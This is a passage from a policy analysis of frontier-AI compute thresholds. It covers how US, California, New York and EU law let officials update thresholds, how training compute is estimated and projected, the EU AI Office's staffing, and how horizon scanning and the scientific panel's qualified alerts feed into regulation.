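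The Commerce Department began to use this power in September 2024, when it proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised one of the criteria for computing clusters, network speed, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule, ending the updating power after less than fifteen months. The order's initial threshold survives in the laws of California, New York and South Korea, but none of them gives an official comparable freedom to replace it.

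### Legal limits on delegation in the United States

A federal statute would be harder to revoke than an executive order, but Congress's power to delegate is limited. Suppose Congress passed a law on frontier AI that set a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Commerce update that threshold. Three legal doctrines would affect what changes the Secretary could make.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not delegate its power to make law, but it may let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the fees that pay for a federal telephone and internet subsidy. A statute that required the agency to keep the threshold at a level that covers models capable of helping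 to cause mass casualties would very probably pass, though one that let the Secretary regulate whichever AI models the Secretary thought fit might not.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot read an existing power as letting it decide a matter of vast economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it to do so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a general clause in a clean-air law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity supply away from coal. Moving an AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 under an express updating power should raise no such problem. If the Secretary instead cut it to 10^20, bringing thousands of ordinary software companies under the law, those companies could argue that Congress had never clearly approved so large a change.

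For forty years, US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves which reading is best. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, a court could reject the Secretary's definition even if it was reasonable. But the ruling also recognised that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A court would then mainly check whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and reasoned properly. The Institute for Law and AI therefore advises Congress to state plainly that the agency may both set the definition and update it.

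These doctrines apply to federal agencies, and the states have their own versions. California's courts let the legislature delegate once it has settled the fundamental policy and supplied adequate standards. The Attorney General's proposed power, with its stated aim and five factors, had a good chance of meeting that test, so politics explains its removal better than law. New York's courts are stricter in one relevant respect. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. If DIGIT wrote a rule to bring distilled models back under the RAISE Act, opponents could make an even stronger argument, because the legislature deliberately removed them.

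### Choosing an updater

The Institute for Law and AI advises legislators to choose carefully who will update a rule and to limit that body's options. An agency with deep technical knowledge may be close to the industry it regulates, while a prosecutor who is independent of the industry may not understand the technology. A legislature that has less trust in its updater will want tighter limits. It could allow changes only within a range, such as between 10^25 and 10^27, or only to measures named in the statute.

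Such limits become a problem when the risk theory behind them fails. For example, an updater restricted to a range of compute values can do nothing useful once compute stops predicting danger. The July version of SB 53 handled this better than most. It let the Attorney General change the measure itself, left the decision about smaller developers to the legislature, and required a report if that decision began to look wrong.

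The opposing view is that legislators should set the definitions themselves. Deciding who must obey a law is one of the most political choices in it, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Companies can also plan around a number that changes only after a public vote in the legislature. New York provides some evidence that legislatures can act quickly. Its amendment, which replaced the definitions and much else, became law 98 days after the governor signed the original Act. But she and the legislature's leaders had agreed on the changes before she signed the Act, and few later corrections will start with such agreement.

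There is a strong case for having legislatures decide whom to regulate and why, but a much weaker one for having them set the numerical threshold. A threshold may need to change every year or two as training becomes cheaper, and a legislature that must pass a bill each time will probably delay some changes. Korea's division of labour seems better suited to this than California's. A state worried about an unaccountable regulator could borrow the EU's safeguard and give legislators a few months to reject each new threshold.

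### A company that fine-tunes an open model

Instead of training large models themselves, many companies take an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned parameters for anyone to use, and fine-tune it, or train it a little further for a particular job. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Whether SB 53 covers such a company depends on whether the original developer's compute counts or only the company's own.

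A hotel chain with annual revenue of $2 billion might download an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then use another 10^23 operations to train it to handle bookings.

| Whose compute counts | Total | Result for the hotel chain |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer's and the chain's | 2.001 × 10^26 | A large frontier developer with the full set of duties |
| The chain's alone | 10^23 | Not covered; a thousandth of the threshold |
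| Both, but only for companies with a substantial AI business | 2.001 × 10^26 | Not covered, though an AI company doing the same would be |

On the first count, customising a booking assistant would require the chain to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including helping someone build a biological weapon. On the second, an AI company could build a product of almost frontier-level ability on someone else's model and have no duties under the law. Curl proposes the third count as a compromise and suggests that the Department of Technology adopt it, although the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

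The statute's wording supports arguments both for and against treating the hotel chain as a frontier developer. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Curl concludes that the law seems to add all of this compute together, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definition covers them. But a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the hotel chain has used only 10^23 operations. If the original developer's compute counted as the chain's own, the requirement that the person has used that much would add little. The requirement might still cover developers who have started a large training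 run but not finished it, so the narrower reading, which excludes the chain, is better but not certain.

The broader reading is also hard to apply. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, as Curl notes, so neither a company building on it nor a regulator could be sure of the total. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this difficulty with a proportional test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the hotel chain used 0.05 percent. If the original amount is unknown, a fixed figure applies instead.

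The narrower reading also leaves a gap. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked California in September 2025 to clarify that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. If the original developer is not responsible for the modified model and the company that modified it is not a frontier developer, nobody has to assess the version that customers use. The gap matters little for a booking assistant, but much more if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.

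DIGIT could probably settle the question for New York by regulation, because it would be explaining an unclear phrase rather than changing a number. No California agency has a comparable power, so unless the legislature amends SB 53, the Attorney General's enforcement decisions and the courts will settle it there. The same words could then cover the hotel chain in one state but not the other.

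## How to calculate a new compute threshold

To calculate a new compute threshold, an official needs a way to measure training compute and a forecast of how fast it will grow. The official must also decide which models the threshold should cover, because technical progress raises the appropriate number for one purpose and lowers it for another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance for the EU. It is one of the six reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

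### Measuring training compute

Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

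Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The short formula's result is about 6% lower because it leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. That computation grows with the length of the passage, and some of Llama's training used very long passages.

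Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs about as much compute per token as a model that has 50 billion parameters and uses them all.

The alternative is to start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips the developer used by their maximum speed, how long they ran and the share of that maximum they achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the maximum. At 40%, the cluster would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But somebody who knew the chips and the training time, but not the share achieved, could put the total anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25.

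Developers know their own figures, so their estimates should be much closer. For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both results and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the official figure would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

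The formula requires the size of the model and of its training data, which many companies treat as trade secrets. The hardware method requires companies to disclose less, but it cannot distinguish computation that counts towards the threshold from other work on the same chips, and it misses anything that ran on another company's machines. Erben and colleagues prefer that regulators mainly use the hardware method because it is simple and works for any training technique.

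When a developer publishes nothing about how it trained a model, the research group Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Errors of this size seldom matter for models far from the threshold, but five of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as above it have estimates of 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a slightly different method could remove them from the list.

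### The Joint Research Centre framework

Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds work best for picking out the most advanced models, and suggest aiming for the top 10 to 20. In their framework, the regulator first ranks models by training compute and chooses how many to cover. It then projects growth until the next review, so that the threshold does not go out of date before then. Finally, it checks that it has the staff to assess that many models.

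Suppose a regulator wants to cover the top 15 models, and the fifteenth largest used 10^26 FLOP. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, or roughly doubles every six months. With reviews twice a year, the regulator would set the threshold at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so that it still covers only about 15 models when the next review begins. But at first it would cover fewer than 15, because it would miss the models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With yearly reviews, the threshold would have to be about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the initial gap would be wider, which is a good reason to review often.

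Under the framework, the regulator also adjusts the threshold in response to evidence about risk. If evaluations of the covered models keep showing little danger, the regulator should raise it. When a dangerous capability spreads to models that need less compute, Erben and colleagues would rather the regulator use other powers, such as designating models individually, and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would bring in many older models that nobody is worried about. They also want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds, because a training run typically takes two to six months and companies plan it well in advance.

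On this basis they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 covered too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Three ways to update, and how developers could exploit them

A regulator can apply the framework through an automatic formula, at fixed dates, or through an expert body that watches the field continuously. Developers could exploit any of these methods because they control much of the information the regulator needs.

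| Method | Main advantage | How developers could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run | Adjusts without anyone having to decide | Announce or conceal a very large run to move the threshold |
| Review at fixed dates, once or twice a year | Companies know when changes will come | Time training, releases and disclosures around the review |
| Continuous assessment by an expert body | Can respond to a sudden advance | Reveal a capability at a convenient moment, without ever releasing the model |

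The formula is the easiest to exploit, because a single company can control its only input. On Epoch AI's list, which dates from about mid-2025, the largest training run is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The next largest estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would be 4.6 × 10^25 if xAI's figure was public and 1.5 × 10^25 if it was not. Thirteen models on the list have estimates between those two thresholds, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A company could therefore free its own smaller models from regulation by publicising one giant model, or keep its rivals' models covered by hiding it. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among leading models instead, which would give each company less influence over the threshold.

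Updating the threshold on fixed dates could encourage developers to delay releases. If they expected it to double from 10^26 FLOP in January, a company that finished a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in November might wait two months to release it. An expert body could avoid this by changing the threshold at any time, but then developers could not be sure which rules would apply to a model once they had trained it. Erben and colleagues lean towards the expert body because its staff would build up knowledge that an occasional committee would not, although they also suggest reviews twice a year. The two approaches fit together well, because scheduled reviews would handle ordinary growth and the experts could call an extra one after a breakthrough. A minimum period between changes would help companies plan.

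### Tracking the frontier or a fixed capability

Somebody has to decide what the threshold is for before any of these methods can produce a number. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right figure in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and an official has to update it three years later.

A threshold meant to cover models near the frontier has to rise as the largest training runs grow. If they grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises about 91-fold (4.5^3) in three years, to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold meant to cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 has to fall as developers learn to train more efficiently. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the threshold falls 27-fold over the same period, to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both calculations are valid updates of the same threshold, but their results differ about 2,500-fold.

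If frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e each year, the two thresholds differ by a factor of (g × e)^t after t years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts g at 5 since 2020. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of 3 to 60 for e.

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Yearly fall for a fixed capability | Threshold tracking the frontier after three years | Threshold tracking capability after three years | Gap |
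|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2,500-fold |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,400-fold |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 125,000-fold |
| 5-fold | 60-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 27 million-fold |

A threshold that tracks capability soon becomes impractical. If it starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls tenfold a year, after three years it reaches 10^22 FLOP, which the Commission rejected as too low even for deciding which models count as general-purpose. If it falls 60-fold a year, a single H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed could then reach the threshold in about 32 hours. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of more advanced AI, accepts that a threshold must fall whenever developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below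 it. But he expects that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if efficiency kept improving, for instance once one consumer chip was enough to train such a model.

A capability-based threshold should arguably also fall more slowly than efficiency improves. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts to it. If software companies use AI to find and fix their security flaws, for example, a model that could have broken into their systems in 2023 may do little harm in 2026. Nobody has a good yearly figure for this effect, so the formula cannot include it.

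The AI Act's wording mostly favours tracking the frontier, while SB 53 gives some support to both aims. A threshold that rises with the frontier soon stops covering older capabilities. If it were set at a tenth of the largest training run and every developer had access to the best methods, a developer could stay below it and still match the frontier of about 11 months ago, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold. With fivefold growth and tenfold efficiency gains, the developer could match the frontier of seven months ago. So if the most advanced models acquired a dangerous ability this month, models below the threshold could have it before the end of next year.

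### Checking the projection against real models

Extrapolating from an average growth rate can mislead even an official who wants to track the frontier. The largest 2023 model on Epoch AI's list is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP began at about a fifth of the largest known run. An undated summary of Epoch AI's findings lists the largest known run as Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fifth of that is 10^26, the figure Erben and colleagues recommended. Raising the EU threshold 4.5-fold a year for three years would instead put it at about 9 × 10^26, above every training run whose size is publicly known.

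Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, or growth may have slowed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Growth could slow further because training runs cannot keep getting longer. According to Epoch AI, they have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, on current trends, will reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, by around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a threshold tracking the frontier would rise 46-fold in three years instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

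A regulator tracking the frontier would be safest starting from the measured compute of training runs and using growth rates only to project forward to the next review. Developers would have to report their compute confidentially, since public information leaves out the models that matter most. The AI Office can already require such reports from developers above the EU threshold.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

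Estimates of growth in compute agree fairly closely. Epoch AI's 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, which leaves the three-year threshold uncertain by a factor of about 3.4. But the published range for efficiency gains leaves a capability-based threshold uncertain by a factor of 8,000.

Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) infers it from capability scores. The paper combines results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single score. It then measures how much extra compute alone raises the score by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where training methods are the same but compute differs. The frontier improves by about 0.3 points a year more than extra compute explains, and this remainder must come from better methods and data. Achieving the same improvement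 through compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

The step involving Llama is the weak one because estimates based on Llama 2 give a fourfold fall, while those based on Llama 3.1 give a twentyfold fall, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Among the models that used compute most efficiently, they found a ninefold fall, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold.

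MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure. For each level of capability, it finds the successive models that reached that level with less compute than any before, and measures how fast the compute requirement fell. The weighted average across levels is a 60-fold reduction a year, but the median is 16-fold, and the post forecasts 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A comment on the full version of the post objects that a few wasteful models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produce the high result. When the first model to reach a capability uses far more compute than it needs, the next one looks like a huge advance in efficiency.

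If a regulator based the original threshold on a wasteful model, the threshold was too high, and lowering it to match the first large fall in the compute needed would correct that mistake. But it would be wrong to assume the same fall every year after that. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the most efficient models is a better guide, because a regulator who wants to cover a dangerous capability needs to know the least compute with which anyone can reach it.

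Efficiency may also improve at different rates for large and small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The paper estimates that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models is a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a capability-based threshold would fall more slowly as it got lower, and the most extreme figures in the table would never come about.

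*The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews these studies, gives its author's personal best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the improvement to better training data. The Joint Research Centre framework assumes that training compute grows faster than efficiency improves. Erben and colleagues warned that if the reverse were true, thresholds might have to fall, perhaps with a cut-off date to exclude older models. Given estimates of fivefold annual growth in compute and tenfold gains in efficiency, the reverse is probably already true, though the estimates are too uncertain to be confident about it.

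### How many models, and who will check them

The framework's last step compares the number of models above the threshold with the regulator's capacity. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models, so the forecast gives the AI Office little help in deciding how many staff to hire.

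Epoch AI built its own list of 33 models by searching company releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. It was confident about some and acknowledged that it was guessing about ten. It also named 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out, so the total in mid-2025 was probably between 33 and 55. Epoch AI does not count separate versions built on the same training run, and it can only count models that companies have announced.

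GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the count grows at a constant annual rate from 33 in mid-2025 to that range, there would be about 54 to 86 models in December 2026. This rough interpolation combines two organisations' figures, but it agrees with the "tens of models" that observers expected in April and suggests that the top of the Joint Research Centre forecast is far too high.

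Raising the threshold would only temporarily reduce the number of models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection is right, moving to 10^26 now would leave the AI Office with roughly as many models as it would have faced at 10^25 in mid-2025, and the threshold would need to rise again within a year or two.

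Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan reported a similar number, 36, for the evaluation unit in July. If a thorough evaluation took one person-year, and the safety unit's 40 staff spent half their time on evaluations, they could complete 20 a year. That would cover the top 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, but only about a quarter to a third of those now likely to be above 10^25. One person-year is an assumption, and the true figure could easily be several times higher for a model that can act on its own over long periods.

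The Office could grow, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Hiring them will be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office has advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay some technical staff more than $1 million.

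Erben and colleagues treat this shortage of staff as a reason for a higher threshold. The argument is weaker than it looks because most of the AI Act's duties fall on developers. A company above the threshold must meet them whether or not an official examines its model closely. Tax authorities similarly require people to file returns even though they audit only a small share of them. The AI Office could examine the 20 most worrying models in depth each year, sample a few of the others, and rely on notifications and incident reports for the rest.

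## How horizon scanning finds new risks and reaches the rule-maker

Horizon scanning looks for developments that few people have noticed yet, whereas an official who updates a compute threshold works with trends that researchers already measure. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes its targets as emerging issues that are not yet highly visible, or that are about to undergo "a marked step change". An AI regulator might look for a little-known way to build dangerous models cheaply, or for signs that a familiar ability such as hacking is about to improve sharply.

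Horizon scanning can fail because scanners miss or misjudge a development, or because the rule-maker ignores a correct warning. Several public bodies now track advances in AI for governments, but almost no one is required to respond to their findings.

### The steps of a scan

*Models of Horizon Scanning*, a study by the German institute Fraunhofer ISI for the European Commission, found no single model that suits every organisation. The EU's environment agency, the EEA, divides the work into framing the scan, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. It also proposes methods that need no dedicated budget. Scans that rely on expert judgement usually include the following steps.

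| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Papers, patents, news, incident reports, tips from researchers | A long list of possible issues |
| Filtering | The long list | A shorter list, without duplicates, familiar issues or issues outside the scan's scope |
| Scoring | The shorter list, with background on each issue | A ranking, and a record of where experts disagree |
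| Writing up | The top-ranked issues | A short account of each, with the evidence and its gaps |
| Handing over | The report | A decision by someone with power to act, or no response |

Suppose a team scanning for the AI Office finds a paper about a small model distilled from a much larger one. The small model finds software flaws almost as well as the large one but took only 10^24 FLOP to train. The team adds the paper to its long list and keeps it after filtering because the result suggests that compute may be becoming a worse proxy for danger.

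Experts then score the remaining issues, usually in Delphi rounds. Each expert scores the issues privately, sees the group's anonymous scores and reasons, and scores again. Suppose five experts rate from 1 to 10 how likely such models are to undermine the threshold within two years, and their scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9. The median is 3, so the issue ranks low. The expert who gave the 9 explains that two other laboratories have reproduced the result. In the next round the scores are 4, 6, 6, 7 and 9, and the median rises to 6.

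Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate. But some experts move their scores towards the median only because the others scored near it, and ranking by median can put a warning that only one person understands near the bottom of the list. A good report therefore gives the spread of scores as well as the ranking.

Conservation scientists have used a version of this method every year since 2009 to look for new threats and opportunities for wildlife. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) drew on a team of 20 people from universities, conservation charities, government agencies and the magazine WIRED. Each year, team members ask their colleagues for ideas and score each idea from 1 to 1,000, giving the highest scores to issues that are both little known and likely to matter. They research the highest-scoring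 ideas, meet to discuss them, score them again and publish the top 15.

Technology scans vary more. The OECD working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Their organisers ranged from government units to international initiatives, and some have begun to use AI to analyse their sources. The OECD identifies two weaknesses, difficulty in interpreting early signals and a lack of robust standards. The first is hard to avoid, because a single surprising paper may be a fluke, and by the time others have confirmed it the signal is no longer early. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which contributed to the OECD's work, collected 64 recent, openly available technology scans. Without shared standards, a government that reads several scans cannot easily tell whether a high priority in one means the same as in another.

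A team that wants a regulator to act also has to connect its finding to a power the regulator holds. A useful report on the distilled model would explain that the 10^25 FLOP threshold misses it, that the Commission can designate it individually, and that lowering the threshold to 10^24 would also bring in many harmless models. A report that only called distillation "an important trend" would be easy to ignore.

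### Missed developments and false alarms

Scanners can miss a development that later matters, or raise a false alarm about one that does not. Most evidence on their accuracy concerns false alarms, because researchers can look up old warnings more easily than they can list everything the scanners missed.

Ten years after the first global conservation scan, Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 issues on its 2009 list. Eleven of them (about 73%) had proved worth watching. Five of these, including microplastic pollution, had become major global issues and the other six had grown in importance, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. Of the remaining four issues, three had not emerged and one had had little effect.

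This is a good record, but the score would have been the same if the scan had missed a dozen larger threats. Some of the reviewers had also run the original scan, and the reviewers had to use their own judgment to decide how much each issue had grown.

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) measured both missed technologies and false alarms in British health-technology scanning. The National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new drugs, devices and procedures that it expected to have a large impact. The study compared the Centre's predictions with experts' views of each technology's impact three to five years later. The Centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved to have a high impact and had correctly passed over 73% of the others, but only 14% of its warnings were right. These percentages correspond to roughly the following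 counts.

| | High impact | Lower impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted high impact | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Centre predicted lower impact | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

The Centre's warnings were useful even though 30 were false alarms and only five were correct, because high-impact technologies were rare. An official with time to examine 35 of the 118 technologies would have found five of the seven important ones by following the Centre's advice, and about two by choosing at random. With so few important technologies, the 71% share that the Centre identified is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 92%. The study also could not count technologies that the Centre never noticed.

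Simpson and colleagues also pointed out that an effective warning can look like a false alarm, because an expensive treatment has less impact if the warning helps the health service control its spread. Similarly, if an AI developer adds safeguards after a warning about its model and no attack follows, critics may conclude that the model was never dangerous.

How many false alarms a regulator can tolerate depends on what it does after each one. Five useful warnings out of 35 is a good result if each warning leads an official to spend a week studying a model, but it would be unacceptable if each led to a ban. It makes sense to respond to early signals with modest steps, such as a request for information, and to demand stronger evidence before changing a rule.

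Horizon scanning for AI may find it hard to match even this record. A new medicine spends years in clinical trials, many of which appear in public registers, so health scanners can spot it early. AI developers have no comparable register, and a training run usually takes only months.

### Who scans for AI regulators

In the EU, the Joint Research Centre searches scientific papers and patents for weak signals of new technologies and runs foresight exercises for the rest of the Commission. It can recommend changes to AI rules, but the Commission doesn't have to respond. More than a year after the Centre published Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the compute threshold, the threshold has very probably not changed.

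The AI Office both monitors the technology and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so its findings have the shortest path to a decision. Uuk reported that in November 2026 it presented a stocktaking of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, covering models' capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A technological stocktaking was also on the agenda when the AI Board met two days later. These meetings put the findings in front of member states and outside stakeholders, but both bodies only advise. The AI Act does not require the Commission to change a threshold or a list after a stocktaking, or to explain why it has not.

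Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and publishes research on how their abilities are changing. The department also set up a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy. Neither the institute nor the team is a regulator, and Britain has no general AI statute that a minister would have to reconsider in response to their findings.

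The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It evaluates American and foreign AI models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It works with companies largely through voluntary agreements. Its findings may persuade the Secretary of Commerce or Congress, but its June 2025 mandate did not require either to respond.

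Much of the British and American work is testing rather than horizon scanning in the strict sense. A test measures how well a model does something officials already worry about. It can reveal a sharp rise in hacking ability, for example, but is less likely to uncover a danger nobody has written a test for. Finding those dangers takes a broader search and people with time to follow leads, most of which come to nothing.

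### The scientific panel's qualified alerts

The AI Act has one formal route by which an outside warning can lead to a decision. Under Articles 68 and 90, its scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert about a general-purpose model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The experts also advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk tier and help develop ways of evaluating models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

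According to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. Suspicion is a low standard, so the panel can act before anyone has suffered harm. An alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the model's provider.

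The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Suppose some panel members want to issue an alert about the distilled model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. They may start work on their own initiative. If they need the developer's internal test results, the rapporteur, a member appointed by the secretariat to lead the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must approve this request, and the AI Office may refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. Issuing the alert takes a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members.

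The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do, so it can lengthen the process by asking the panel for more information. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, or start the process of requiring safeguards or restrictions on the model's sale. It must tell the AI Board before taking these measures. The Commission could also designate the distilled model as posing systemic risk. If the AI Office decides to take no measures, it must close the alert.

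This deadline forces a quick decision, but the implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. The panel could spend months establishing that a model was dangerous and never learn why the AI Office disagreed. The regulation does require reasons when the AI Office refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help.

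The working conditions also discourage alerts. The Commission pays panel members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work without pay. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see documents the AI Office obtains from a developer. The other 57 members may therefore have to vote on an alert without reading some of the main evidence.

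Alerts also deal with individual models, so they are poorly suited to reporting that a theory of risk has failed. The panel could use an alert to warn about one distilled model, but not to warn that distillation had made compute a poor proxy for danger in general. A danger from thousands of modest models working together would not fit either, because no single model or provider would be responsible. The panel can include such concerns in its general advice, but the two-week deadline does not apply to advice.

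Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission originally planned to rely on the alerts to monitor models in the year before August 2026, when it gained its full powers of investigation. But for ten of those twelve months it had appointed no experts who could issue one.

The panel has probably not issued any alerts since then either. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026 describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alerts. The implementing regulation does not expressly require alerts to be published, so the panel could have issued one confidentially. At that meeting, the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

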